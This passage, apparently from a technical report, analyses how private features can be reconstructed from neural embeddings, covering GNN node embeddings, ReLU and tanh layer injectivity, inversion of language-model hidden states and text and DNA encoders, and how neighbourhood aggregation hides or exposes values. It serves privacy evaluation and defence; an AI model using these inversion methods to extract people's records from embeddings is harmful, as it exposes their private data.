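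These percentages compare logarithms, so they understate the difference in probability. In one set-up, the average log-probabilities with the embedding were −10.4 for the true names and −13.3 for the false ones, which makes each true token about 19 times as probable as a false one if the logarithms are natural. Most of that gap arose because the embedding made the false names less likely, lowering their average from −11.3 to −13.3, while it raised the average for the true names only from −11.05 to −10.4. The embedding would therefore help an attacker choose between two candidate names much more than it would help them produce the right name without candidates.

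It is also less certain that the names came from the training data. The attacker without the embedding sees only the words before each name, whereas the embedding covers the whole masked sentence, so it may help by conveying later words that make a false name implausible. Repeating the comparison on sentences outside the embedding models' training data would separate the two explanations.

For a GNN, the tester can train the decoder twice, once on the real embeddings and once on embeddings shuffled among the nodes. Both decoders learn what typical nodes look like, but only the first receives information about the node it is reconstructing. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they ran no such control and so cannot separate the embedding's contribution from the decoder's knowledge of English. This matters more for their BERTScore than for their exact matches, since a whole sentence of 60 to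 80 characters is hard to guess by chance.

### Averages and exposed nodes

Suppose an attack perfectly recovers the features of 10 of a bank's 1,000 accounts and does no better than the feature mean on the rest. If all accounts contribute equally to the baseline error, R² is 0.01, so the embeddings look safe even though the attack has recovered every feature of those ten accounts.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, measured the gap between average and worst-case exposure to membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data. They tested an attack on an image classifier with a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. The attack identified 4% of all training images, but it identified the most exposed image in 99.9% of the cases where that image was in the training data. The images most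 at risk were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual.

Errors in reconstructed node features show a similar spread. *Gradient Inversion Attack on Graph Neural Networks* reports attacks on 20 nodes from each of three datasets, using the gradients of a GCN. On a network of GitHub developers, the mean normalised root error was 1.27, worse than guessing zeros. But the best-recovered node had an error of 0.18, the lowest for any GCN node in the three datasets.

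Wen and colleagues recommend reporting coverage, the share of the true records that are the closest match to at least one reconstruction, because mean squared error can fall even as the reconstructions resemble a smaller part of the data. In one attack on a face classifier, mean squared error fell from 0.128 to 0.041 as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 faces, but coverage fell from 100% to under 8%.

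A tester can also inflate the results by using the true features to choose among reconstructions. In the small layer from the earlier example, the inputs (2.5, 2.5), (1.5, 3.5) and (3, 2) all match the embedding exactly. If the tester runs three searches and reports whichever result is closest to the true features, the reconstruction can appear perfect even though the embedding doesn't determine which input is correct. Wen and colleagues allow an attacker to generate extra candidates only if it selects among them without information about the target data.

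### When an attack fails

A successful attack proves that embeddings leak, but a failed attack does not prove they are safe, because it may have been weak, badly tuned or short of information. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* reports an attack on handwritten digits whose error was 0.0089, well below the nearest-record threshold, when the attacker knew the model's initial weights. Without them, the error rose to 0.0695, three times the threshold. A tester who had tried only the second version might have concluded that the model was safe.

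Tuning the attack can matter as much. *Gradient Inversion Attack on Graph Neural Networks* reports a single run of the optimiser for each attack and notes that a real attacker might do much better by restarting it from several points. The poor average result it reports for the GCN is therefore not an upper limit on what the gradients reveal.

An attack can also fail because it isn't adapted to the defence. Aerni and colleagues re-examined five defences with attacks adapted to each, focusing on the most vulnerable records, and found about ten times as much leakage as the standard evaluation had. One of the five defences scrambles a classifier's confidence scores but leaves its predicted label unchanged, so it stops attacks that use the scores but not attacks that use only the label. In Guo and colleagues' system, clients share running averages of embeddings, so an adaptive attacker would train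 a decoder on running averages too. Ruling out attacks that nobody has tried requires a mathematical bound on the error.

### A convincing test

The tester should first state what the attacker can see, what it knows, which auxiliary data it holds and what it is trying to recover. Zhou and colleagues compare attacks by similar criteria. For a curious bank, the list would include the model's weights, its own customers' records, the transfers it can observe and every version of an embedding it has received. The tester should then try both a matching search and a decoder, adapt them to the system, allow restarts, and repeat the decoder attack with shuffled embeddings.

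The tester should report the share of nodes whose features the attack recovers to a stated accuracy, with separate figures for the nodes likely to be most exposed, such as those with a single neighbour or very unusual features. The tester should choose these nodes in advance or repeat the attack on them, because the lowest error among thousands of nodes may be luck. Aerni and colleagues plant artificial records that imitate the most vulnerable ones, and a tester could do the same with artificial accounts in a graph.

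To measure how much protection the non-linear function φ adds, the tester needs to train a new decoder on the output of a second encoder with the same weights, width and aggregation but no φ. Any protection that remains comes from W and the aggregation. The tester can also use the linear encoder to check the attack. An attacker who knows W can recover the aggregated features exactly from a wide enough linear layer. If the attack cannot do this, it is too weak for its failure on the non-linear encoder to be evidence that φ protects the features.

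## What the non-linear layer hides

Three obstacles can stop a recipient from recovering the vector that enters a GNN layer. If the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, the weight matrix W maps some different vectors to the same output. The function φ may also map different numbers to the same value, as ReLU does when it sets all negative numbers to zero. Even if only one input fits the embedding, finding it may take too much computation. Calling the layer "non-linear" does not distinguish between these obstacles, but the computational one, unlike lost information, lasts only until someone finds a better attack.

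### What ReLU discards

Suppose a ReLU layer has a weight matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and an attacker knows W. The layer has more outputs than inputs, and multiplying by W loses no information. For the input (2, 1), this multiplication gives (2, 1, 1). All three numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the attacker can read the input from the first two.

For the input (−2, 1), W gives (−2, 1, −3), which ReLU turns into (0, 1, 0). The attacker learns that the second coordinate is 1 and that the first is not positive. The last output shows only that the first coordinate is at most 1, which the attacker already knows. The input (−5, 1) produces the same embedding.

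A positive output therefore gives the attacker an equation, while a zero gives only an inequality. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact condition for a ReLU layer to be injective, meaning that no two inputs share an output. The layer is injective if and only if, for every input, the rows of W that give a positive or zero result before the ReLU include enough independent rows to solve for that input. A layer with fewer than twice as many outputs as inputs cannot meet this condition. Adding the rows (−1, 0) and (0, −1) would repair the example, because the input (−2, 1) would then give (0, 1, 0, 2, 0), and the 2 reveals the missing coordinate.

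Few GNN layers are likely to be that wide. The Cora layer in the FedGCN experiments has 16 outputs for 1,433 inputs. Even a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs would hide a good deal. With random weights, about half its outputs would be zero, leaving the attacker with about 50 equations for 100 unknowns. Puthawala and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a large random layer needs about 2.1 times as many outputs as inputs before an attacker can invert it at a given point. They found that the ratio has to be higher, somewhere between 3.4 and 10.5, for every input to give a different output.

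How much ReLU protects also depends on the range of the features, and therefore partly on preprocessing done for reasons other than privacy. If both coordinates in the example are quantities that cannot be negative, such as a customer's age and number of cards, the first two outputs always equal the input and ReLU hides nothing. If the bank first standardises its data by subtracting the average, many of the values become negative and the same layer hides some of them.

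### Functions that discard nothing

Tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small slope, such as 0.1, whereas ReLU replaces them with zero. Both tanh and leaky ReLU give different numbers different outputs, so an attacker can undo them one output at a time. In the example, leaky ReLU turns (−2, 1, −3) into (−0.2, 1, −0.3), and dividing the negative entries by 0.1 restores the original. Tanh turns the same vector into roughly (−0.964, 0.762, −0.995), and the inverse of tanh restores the original. With either function, the layer is injective whenever W is.

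In exact arithmetic, tanh and leaky ReLU remove no information beyond what W has already removed. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the tanh of any number above about 9 rounds to 1, so inputs of 12 and 5,000 give the same output. An attacker who inverts leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 multiplies any error in a negative output by 100.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, gives a general rule for how much rounding an attacker can tolerate. For a finite set of possible inputs, the margin m is the smallest distance between any two of their embeddings. All the embeddings stay distinct as long as the error in each is below m/2. If a system rounds each of the d numbers in an embedding to a multiple of δ, a sufficient condition is

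$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For 128 numbers and a margin of 1, any rounding step below 0.088 leaves every input identifiable. A designer who relies on rounding for privacy therefore needs to check that the margin is small.

### Why a narrow layer can still identify its input

Cora's narrow layer gives many vectors the same output, but most of those vectors could not describe a paper, because word features are all 0 or 1. Inputs restricted in this way can be recoverable even from a smaller output. For example, three binary features with weights 1, 2 and 4 have a different weighted sum, from 0 to 7, for each of their eight combinations, so a single number identifies all three. Almost any real weights also give different combinations different sums.

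The totals from 0 to 7 are 1 apart, but as the number of features grows, the possible sums get closer together until rounding makes some of them equal. For Cora, the embedding may be large enough to keep papers distinct. There are about 2¹³⁶ ways to choose 18 words out of 1,433, so identifying a typical paper takes about 136 bits. An embedding of sixteen 32-bit numbers holds 512 bits, or about 256 if ReLU sets half of the numbers to zero. This count shows only that the embedding could identify the paper, and an attacker would still have to find the right combination among 2¹³⁶.

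Inputs that are mostly zero can be recovered after compression even if their other entries are arbitrary numbers. Two vectors with at most k non-zero entries differ in at most 2k places, so W maps all such vectors to different outputs if every set of 2k columns is linearly independent. With random weights, 2k outputs are enough for that. Papers with 18 words would need 36 outputs, however long the vocabulary. The Cora layer has only 16, so sparsity alone is not enough, and an attacker would also have to use the fact that the features are binary. Aggregation makes recovery harder because adding the words of neighbouring papers leaves fewer zeros.

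Designers cannot easily rule out this kind of leak by inspecting W because, as Puthawala and colleagues note, finding the size of the smallest dependent set is NP-hard.

### The proof for language models

This reasoning can extend to deep networks such as language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector called a hidden state for every token. In the common decoder-only design, a hidden state depends on its own token and all the earlier ones, so the last token's hidden state depends on the whole text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that for almost every setting of the weights, different texts have different last-token hidden states, even though many of the steps inside these models lose information for some inputs.

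Nikolaou and colleagues take two different texts and treat the squared distance between their last hidden states as a function of the model's weights. If every part of the model is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point, then so is this distance. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or has probability zero of being zero at randomly drawn weights, so they need only find one setting of the weights that gives the two texts different last hidden states. They choose weights that carry a token on which the texts differ through to the last hidden state. Because the vocabulary and text length are both limited, there are finitely many pairs of texts, so the probability that randomly drawn weights give any pair the same last hidden state is also zero.

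Nikolaou and colleagues show that the chance of training moving the weights onto that set, and so causing a collision, stays at zero after any finite number of steps. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it does not flatten a region with positive volume into one with zero volume. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the result to the model's final output, its next-token probabilities.

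All of this assumes exact real numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in actual models. They compared the last hidden states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no pair closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Since randomly chosen texts are easy to tell apart, they also took the ten texts with the closest hidden states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This produced more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. These tests cover a tiny share of all possible texts, so the distances are more informative than the absence of collisions.

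Storing the model's weights with 4 bits each caused no collisions either. Von Strauss tried rounding the hidden states of Llama and Qwen models, which is a closer parallel to compressing embeddings before sending them. Rounding to 8 bits caused no collisions in the sampled texts, and rounding to 4 bits caused a few, mostly in the deeper layers.

### A unique answer still has to be found

Nikolaou and colleagues also provide an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a text from the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token text takes at most about a million tries, and SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test texts of this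 length exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

An attacker who has only the last hidden state cannot check one token at a time. The proof still guarantees a single answer, but there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. Someone attacking a GNN similarly has one vector for the whole node, not one for each feature.

Even when attacks have every hidden state, and so the same information, their success depends on how they search. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) attacked GPT-2 small by adjusting a free vector until it reproduced the hidden state, then looking for a matching token among the vector's nearest neighbours. They used ten-token texts from the web. With 2,000 candidate tokens, the share of texts recovered exactly rose from about 14% after 250 adjustment steps to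 84% after 2,000. With 10,000 candidates and 2,000 steps, it reached 97.5%. SIPIT recovered all 100 texts used to compare the two methods and was at least 27 times as fast.

Most of the tokens that the attack got wrong were unimportant. In a run on 450 texts, 417 of the 542 errors involved tokens that begin with a space, and the most frequent errors included "the", "and", "of" and the comma. The model's vectors for such common tokens lie close together, so a small error is enough to make the attack pick the wrong token. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover.

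The attacker can also check the recovered text by running it through the model. By the end of the text, the mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger when the reconstruction contained an error than when it was correct. This check is reliable because only one text fits, whereas with a ReLU layer a wrong input can match perfectly.

Recovering a long text from a single vector is much harder. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to recover text from the embeddings of BERT large and of small Llama and Qwen models. The decoders got 35 to 40% of the tokens right in 16-token texts, but only 5 to 6% in 512-token texts. In a similar 512-token test, a decoder for an untrained encoder got 4.7% right, so the trained models' embeddings were little more useful than a random network's.

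Badger concludes that these embeddings contain little information about the input. For the decoder-only models, the injectivity proof suggests instead that the embedding determines the text but a decoder with a limited training budget cannot extract it. Recovery also depends heavily on how the encoder was trained. When Badger trained networks specifically to reproduce their input from one vector, the better of two designs recovered 99.6% of the tokens in 256-token texts. A GNN that detects fraud is trained to classify accounts, which does not require keeping their features easy to recover.

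### Which assumptions hold for GNNs

Several assumptions of the language-model proof also apply to GNNs. Node features, like text, often come from a discrete set. For example, word features are binary, and banks record balances in whole cents. GNNs also start from random weights and learn by gradient descent, although von Strauss points out that the proof doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision training.

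The assumption about φ usually fails for GNNs because most use ReLU, which has a corner at zero and so is not analytic. All 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use analytic activations. In the three-output layer above, the inputs (−2, −1) and (−3, −1) both give (0, 0, 0), and they still do after a small change to any of the weights. The weights that cause this collision fill a region with non-zero volume, so random weights can easily fall in it.

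The argument also needs some setting of the weights to separate each pair of inputs, and aggregation removes this guarantee. If two neighbourhoods have the same average, a GraphSAGE layer multiplies the same vector by W for both, so no choice of W can tell them apart. Von Strauss proved that if even one pair of inputs produces the same output for all weights, no setting of the weights makes the model injective.

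An attacker who already knows the neighbours' features can subtract their contribution from the aggregate. Any two candidates for the target's features then give different inputs to W. If the features are discrete and φ is tanh, a single layer with almost any W maps every candidate to a different output in exact arithmetic, even if that output is only one number. In practice, a 32-bit number has at most 2³² values, so it cannot distinguish 2¹³⁶ possible papers. The embedding's limited precision and width therefore protect the features, and tanh adds no protection.

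*Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023) proves a result for GNNs that does not require known neighbours. If φ is analytic and not a polynomial, and the features come from a countable set, a GNN with random weights and only one number per node can distinguish everything that the Weisfeiler-Leman test distinguishes. This test repeatedly relabels each node according to its own label and those of its neighbours. *On dimensionality of feature vectors in MPNNs* (Bravo, Kozachinskiy and Rojas, 2024) gives a simpler proof. The result covers networks that apply φ to each neighbour's vector before summing. The first layers of GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN sum the raw features first, so the result does not apply to them directly.

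On 600 test graphs, Amir and colleagues found that networks with tanh and two other analytic functions always matched the Weisfeiler-Leman test. With one number per node, ReLU networks failed to match it on 17 graphs and leaky ReLU networks on 7, but with 100 numbers both matched it on all 600. Leaky ReLU can fail even though applying it to a single value loses no information, because it is linear on each side of zero. It gives neighbours with the values 1 and 3 the same total as neighbours with 2 and 2, while tanh gives totals of about 1.76 and 1.93.

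Telling neighbourhoods apart is still much easier than recovering them. Amir and colleagues also proved that inverting such sums is never stable, because two neighbourhoods can have sums that are arbitrarily close relative to the difference between the neighbourhoods. The researchers give no limit on how many bits of precision the network would need.

### Attacks on text embeddings

Commercial text encoders, like a GNN, output one vector per input. In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes tested three encoders with vec2text, an attack that uses two trained networks. An inverter turns the embedding into a first guess at the text. A corrector then compares the guess's embedding with the target embedding and rewrites the text, up to five times in this test. The attacker does not need the encoder's weights but must be able to embed its own texts. The training pairs came from 8.8 million web passages.

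The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and leading or trailing spaces. Each row covers 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters.

| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
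| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

OpenAI's encoder was the easiest to invert in every category. It has the widest embeddings, with 1,536 numbers compared with 1,024 for Mistral's and 768 for GTR-base, but the encoders differ in too many other ways to credit width for the result. The type of text mattered about as much as the encoder. Many health questions follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which may have made them easier to guess. They are also instructions that contain medical keywords, so the 47.4% does not apply to patient records.

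Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack once and did not try a wider search over candidate sentences, so these rates may understate the leak. With its strongest settings, vec2text had recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, although on different data.

### Attacks on DNA embeddings

A DNA sequence is written with four letters, so there are finitely many possible inputs of a given length. In research first posted in March 2026, Kreuer and colleagues tested three encoders, Evo 2, NTv2 and DNABERT-2. Each encoder computes a vector for every piece of the sequence, and the researchers averaged these vectors into one embedding. They trained a decoder for each encoder on stretches of the human reference genome, then tested each decoder on 50,000 other stretches of each length.

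They measured similarity by how many letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the reconstruction. Random letters score between 34 and 44%, depending on the sequence length. Each cell in the table below gives the average similarity and then the share of sequences recovered exactly.

| Length in letters | Evo 2 | NTv2 | DNABERT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.9% / 0.6% | 98.3% / 88.0% | 55.8% / 5.5% |
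| 25 | 99.7% / 96.2% | 97.9% / 71.1% | 52.8% / 0.2% |
| 50 | 92.9% / 31.8% | 87.5% / 17.5% | 52.0% / 0.1% |
| 100 | 66.5% / 1.6% | 67.5% / 4.2% | 50.8% / 0.0% |

A decoder could score well by memorising the reference genome, so the researchers also tested sequences from real people. Of the 25-letter sequences, 338 contained a genetic variant and did not appear in the decoders' training data. The decoder for Evo 2 recovered 326 of them exactly and the one for NTv2 recovered 248, which memorisation cannot explain. The decoder for DNABERT-2 recovered none.

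Short DNA sequences are easy to reconstruct, however. Twenty-five letters hold at most 50 bits, and Evo 2 turns them into 4,096 numbers. The hidden layer in the Cora experiments has to fit about 136 bits per paper into 16 numbers, and aggregation then mixes in information from neighbouring papers.

DNABERT-2's embeddings may still contain the information despite its better scores. In samples of 2,000 sequences per length, no encoder gave two sequences the same embedding. The choice of layer also mattered in a smaller experiment with 25-letter sequences, where embeddings from DNABERT-2's third layer gave a similarity of 72%, compared with 50% for its twelfth and final layer. But for NTv2 and Evo 2, the first layer tested was not the easiest to invert, so depth does not reliably predict how much an embedding reveals.

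An attacker also doesn't need accurate reconstructions to identify someone. Kreuer and colleagues tried to pick the right person out of 1,000, using reconstructed 25-letter sequences from known places in the genome where people often differ. They were right 99% of the time using 32 such places with Evo 2 or NTv2, and 256 with DNABERT-2, whose decoder almost never recovered a sequence exactly.

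## What neighbourhood aggregation hides

Without W and φ, a GNN layer only replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own features and its neighbours'. Across the whole graph, the layer multiplies the feature matrix X by a matrix M, whose entry $M_{vu}$ is the weight of node u in node v's sum. After L layers, the features are $M^L X$. Wu and colleagues use this linear model, followed by one weight matrix, for their theory. M acts on each feature separately, so the examples below need only one number per account.

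A single embedding gives an attacker one equation. If the account has four neighbours, that equation has five unknowns and infinitely many solutions. But an attacker with the embeddings of all N accounts has N equations for N unknowns, and whether they have a unique solution depends on the graph.

### Two graphs with three accounts

Suppose account b deals with a and c, but a and c do not deal with each other. Each account's new value is the average of its own value and its neighbours':

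$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If a, b and c have the values 10, 2 and 6, their averages are 6, 6 and 4. An attacker who knows the edges can recover all three values from these averages. Multiplying b's average by 3 gives a + b + c = 18, and multiplying a's average by 2 gives a + b = 12, so c is 6. Multiplying c's average by 2 gives b + c = 8, so b is 2 and a is 10.

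Now suppose a and c also deal with each other, so the three accounts form a triangle. Each account's embedding is then the average of all three values, which is 6, so the attacker has received the same equation three times. It knows that the values add up to 18, but (10, 2, 6), (6, 6, 6) and (18, 0, 0) all fit. More layers of averaging would leave every embedding at 6.

The same thing happens in larger graphs wherever two connected accounts have all their other neighbours in common. Every average gives the two accounts equal weight, so subtracting 1 from one account's value and adding it to the other's leaves every embedding unchanged, at any depth. The attacker can learn the sum of the two values from the embeddings but nothing about how it is split, whatever W and φ are and however much computing power the attacker has.

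Other graphs give partial protection that is hard to spot. In a chain of five accounts, adding 1 to the first and fourth values and subtracting 1 from the second and fifth leaves every average unchanged, so the attacker cannot recover those four values. The attacker can still recover the middle value by subtracting the sum for the first account from the sum for the second. In a chain of six accounts, the attacker can recover all six values.

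*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) gives a general test for a closely related problem. The attacker writes one row of weights for each value it receives, then simplifies the rows by Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations. If a simplified row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the attacker can recover the node matching the 1 exactly. The test uses only the weights, so a system's designers could run it before anyone shares data. El Mrini and colleagues found no simpler way to describe the exposed nodes by the graph's shape.

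A bank in a federated system usually has fewer equations than this, because it receives embeddings only for other banks' boundary accounts. Those embeddings also depend on the features of accounts whose own embeddings the bank never receives. If a company publishes an embedding for every node, anyone with access to them has the full set of equations.

### Averages of yes-or-no features

An average that the attacker cannot split into individual values may still reveal a lot if the features are binary. In the triangle, an average of 0 means that none of the accounts has the feature, and an average of 1 means that all of them do, so the attacker is unsure which accounts have it only when the average is 1/3 or 2/3.

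Most word features in Cora are 0, so most averages are too. A typical paper and its four or so neighbours have about 18 words each, so together they contain at most 90 different words. An attacker who recovers their average can rule out the other 1,343. Guessing that the paper contains all 90 would give an F1 of 0.33, since 18 of the guesses would be right. Linked papers often share words, which would shorten the list and raise the score. But the attacker must first undo W, which is hard when the layer is narrow.

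### Undoing several layers

Solving the equations becomes harder with depth because each layer of averaging shrinks the differences between accounts. In the chain a–b–c, for example, M has three eigenvectors, which are patterns of values that M only rescales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue.

| Pattern across a, b, c | Eigenvalue | Error growth when undoing one layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
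| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| (3, −4, 3) | −1/6 | 6 | 36 |

Any set of values is a mixture of these patterns. After L layers, the values 10, 2 and 6 become

$$\tfrac{38}{7}(1,1,1) + 2\left(\tfrac12\right)^L(1,0,-1) + \tfrac67\left(-\tfrac16\right)^L(3,-4,3).$$

To reverse two layers, the attacker must multiply the last pattern, and any error in it, by 36. The exact embeddings after two layers are 6, 5.333… and 5. If the bank rounds them to one decimal place, the middle number becomes 5.3, and the attacker recovers 10.5, 1.3 and 6.5 instead of 10, 2 and 6. A rounding error of 0.03 causes an error of 0.7 for account b.

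The attacker can still tell roughly what each account holds. With 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven digits, the error after two layers would be negligible. After ten layers, the factor for the last pattern is about 60 million, so 32-bit rounding would destroy it. But the factor for (1, 0, −1) is only 1,024, so the attacker could still recover the difference between a and c to within about 0.001.

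Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Deconvolutional Networks on Graph Data*, study this inverse problem for GCNs when the decoder knows the graph. They write each eigenvalue of M as 1 − λ, so undoing a layer multiplies the corresponding pattern by 1/(1 − λ). This factor grows without limit as λ approaches 1, and at λ = 1 the layer erases the pattern, as in the triangle. They prove that if φ is invertible and has a suitable slope at zero, as tanh and leaky ReLU do, direct inversion returns features with more noise than the embeddings had.

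Li and colleagues approximately invert the smoothing, then remove noise with a trained filter. On traffic data from 4,438 road sensors, approximate inversion alone reconstructed how busy each road was with a root mean squared error of 0.11. Adding the filter reduced the error to 0.07. They designed the method to fill in missing data and generate graphs, so this experiment did not test an attack on a deployed system.

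An attacker could also invert more accurately than they did. To save computation, they replace 1/(1 − λ) with 1 + λ + λ² + λ³, which is a poor approximation when λ is above 1. For the chain's last pattern, λ is 7/6, and their formula gives a factor of about 5.1 instead of −6. An attacker could avoid this error on a graph small enough to solve directly.

### Over-smoothing and accuracy

With more layers, the three values in the chain all approach 38/7, or about 5.43. Researchers call this loss of difference between nodes over-smoothing. In a GCN, each node's limiting value is proportional to the square root of one more than its number of neighbours. The limiting values therefore reflect the graph more than any account's features.

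The speed depends on the graph. Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025) prove a rate for GCNs with random weights and no φ in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* Relative to the limiting pattern, everything else shrinks at each layer by a factor equal to the ratio of M's second-largest eigenvalue to its largest, ignoring signs. This ratio is 1/2 for the chain. It is close to 1 for a graph of two communities with few links between them, so a difference between the communities can survive many layers.

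Adding layers to protect privacy can also remove information that a classifier needs. Zhang and colleagues trained separate networks with 2 to 24 layers and compared their accuracy. The table shows how much of the two-layer GCN's accuracy remained at 24 layers.

| Dataset | Accuracy kept at 24 layers |
|---|---|
| OGB-Arxiv (citations) | 9% |
| Cora (citations) | 27% |
| CiteSeer (citations) | 44% |
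| PubMed (citations) | 52% |
| Chameleon (web pages) | 62% |
| Squirrel (web pages) | 85% |
| Amazon Ratings (products) | 86% |

They also measured the effective rank of the embeddings, which is roughly the number of independent patterns with appreciable strength. Its logarithm had an average correlation of 0.91 with accuracy across datasets and models. A GCN deep enough to blur the features severely would therefore be of little use for classifying papers on Cora, but would lose only a modest amount of accuracy on Amazon Ratings.

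Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy* that researchers overstate how much aggregation makes embeddings alike. They measured how similar the embeddings in 128-layer networks became with and without each step. The embeddings converged about as fast with only W and ReLU as in the full network, and much more slowly with only aggregation. They conclude that the main cause is ReLU combined with small initial weights, which together shrink every embedding towards zero.

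Zhang and colleagues agree that small initial weights explain many earlier results on untrained networks, so they trained their own networks and used effective rank, which stays the same when all the embeddings shrink by the same factor. But their experiments do not isolate aggregation as the cause of the lost accuracy, and in their theory both aggregation and φ can reduce the rank.

Shrinking the embeddings hides little from an attacker who knows the weights. If every embedding is a thousand times smaller, the attacker can multiply by a thousand, and floating-point numbers keep about the same number of significant digits at either size. Rescaling cannot recover the values that ReLU sets to zero, but that loss does not come from aggregation.

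Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, are the usual fix for deep networks, but they also weaken whatever protection smoothing gives. Using them with batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, Park and colleagues trained GCNs of up to 1,024 layers with stable accuracy. In the chain, a layer with only averaging and a skip connection has eigenvalues 2, 3/2 and 5/6. Undoing that layer magnifies an error in any of the three patterns by a factor of at most 1.2, compared with up to 6 without the skip connection.

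Park and colleagues also gave every node the same features and trained GCNs on five datasets. The networks reached at least 91.3% of the accuracy they had with the real features. When the graph carries this much of the useful information, a designer may be able to leave out the most sensitive features, which protects them better than any amount of smoothing.

### Mean, sum and separate self-weights

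GCN and the averaging form of GraphSAGE weight neighbours differently, but their aggregation matrices have the same eigenvalues on any given graph, so an attacker who can solve for all the features under one rule can also do so under the other. GIN's self-weight of 1 + ε can change whether this is possible. Many implementations of GraphSAGE differ even more, using one weight matrix for the node's own vector and another for the average of its neighbours' vectors.

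The triangle with values 10, 2 and 6 shows how much the self-weight matters. The last column of the table gives the factor by which the attacker magnifies errors in the differences between accounts.

| Rule | a | b | c | Error growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, or GraphSAGE with one weight matrix | 6 | 6 | 6 | Cannot solve |
| GIN with ε = 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 | Cannot solve |
| GIN with ε = 0.1 | 19 | 18.2 | 18.6 | 10 |
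| Own value plus neighbours' average | 14 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Average plus a skip connection | 16 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

With ε = 0.1, the three GIN outputs add up to 55.8. Each account's value enters that total with a weight of 3.1, so the values add up to 18. Subtracting 18 from each output and multiplying by 10 gives 10, 2 and 6. A small change to ε, perhaps one learned in training to improve accuracy, therefore removes the triangle's protection completely.

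If a layer uses separate weight matrices for a node and its neighbours, it can expose the node's features even when the attacker has only that node's embedding. For example, a layer could output both the sum and the difference of an account's value and its neighbours' average. Account a has a value of 10 and its neighbours average 4, so the outputs are 14 and 6. The attacker can add these and halve the total to recover a's value, but the neighbours' individual values remain mixed in their average. To separate every feature this way, a linear layer needs at least twice as many outputs as there are features, unless the attacker knows something more about the features. With a single weight matrix W, extra outputs do not help, because the layer mixes the node with its neighbours before applying W.

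*GRASPED* (2025), a system for finding anomalies in graphs, smooths values with a heat kernel, which spreads them across the graph as heat spreads through a solid. The kernel multiplies each pattern by $e^{-\lambda}$, which is never zero, so multiplying by $e^{\lambda}$ reverses it. On the triangle, the smoothing would give about 7.5, 4.5 and 6, and the attacker could recover the original values, but errors would grow by a factor of 2.7.

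For binary features, even GCN and plain averaging differ in what they hide. In the chain, a's average can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and an average of 1/2 doesn't show whether a or b has the feature. GCN weights depend on the number of neighbours, so in a's sum, a has a weight of 0.50 and b has a weight of 0.41. The four possible totals are 0, 0.41, 0.50 and 0.91. An attacker who knows how many neighbours each account has can therefore tell from a's total whether each of the two has the feature.

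### What GIN's injective aggregation preserves

GIN is designed to give different neighbourhoods different embeddings. Averaging fails at this because a neighbourhood of one business and one household has the same average as a neighbourhood with two of each, but their sums differ. If each account's type is encoded as a one-hot vector, the sum counts the neighbours of each type, so neighbourhoods with different counts always have different sums. With other features, different neighbourhoods can have the same sum.

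The attacker can use the self-weight to identify which entry belongs to the node itself. With ε = 0, a business with two household neighbours and a household with one business and one household neighbour both have a total of one business and two households. With ε = 0.1, the totals are (1.1, 2) and (1, 2.1), and the decimal shows the node's own type. Similarly, a value of 2.1 for a word feature means that the paper and one neighbour contain the word, whereas 2 means that two neighbours contain it and the paper does not. An attacker who recovers this sum can read all of the paper's words without solving for any other paper's.

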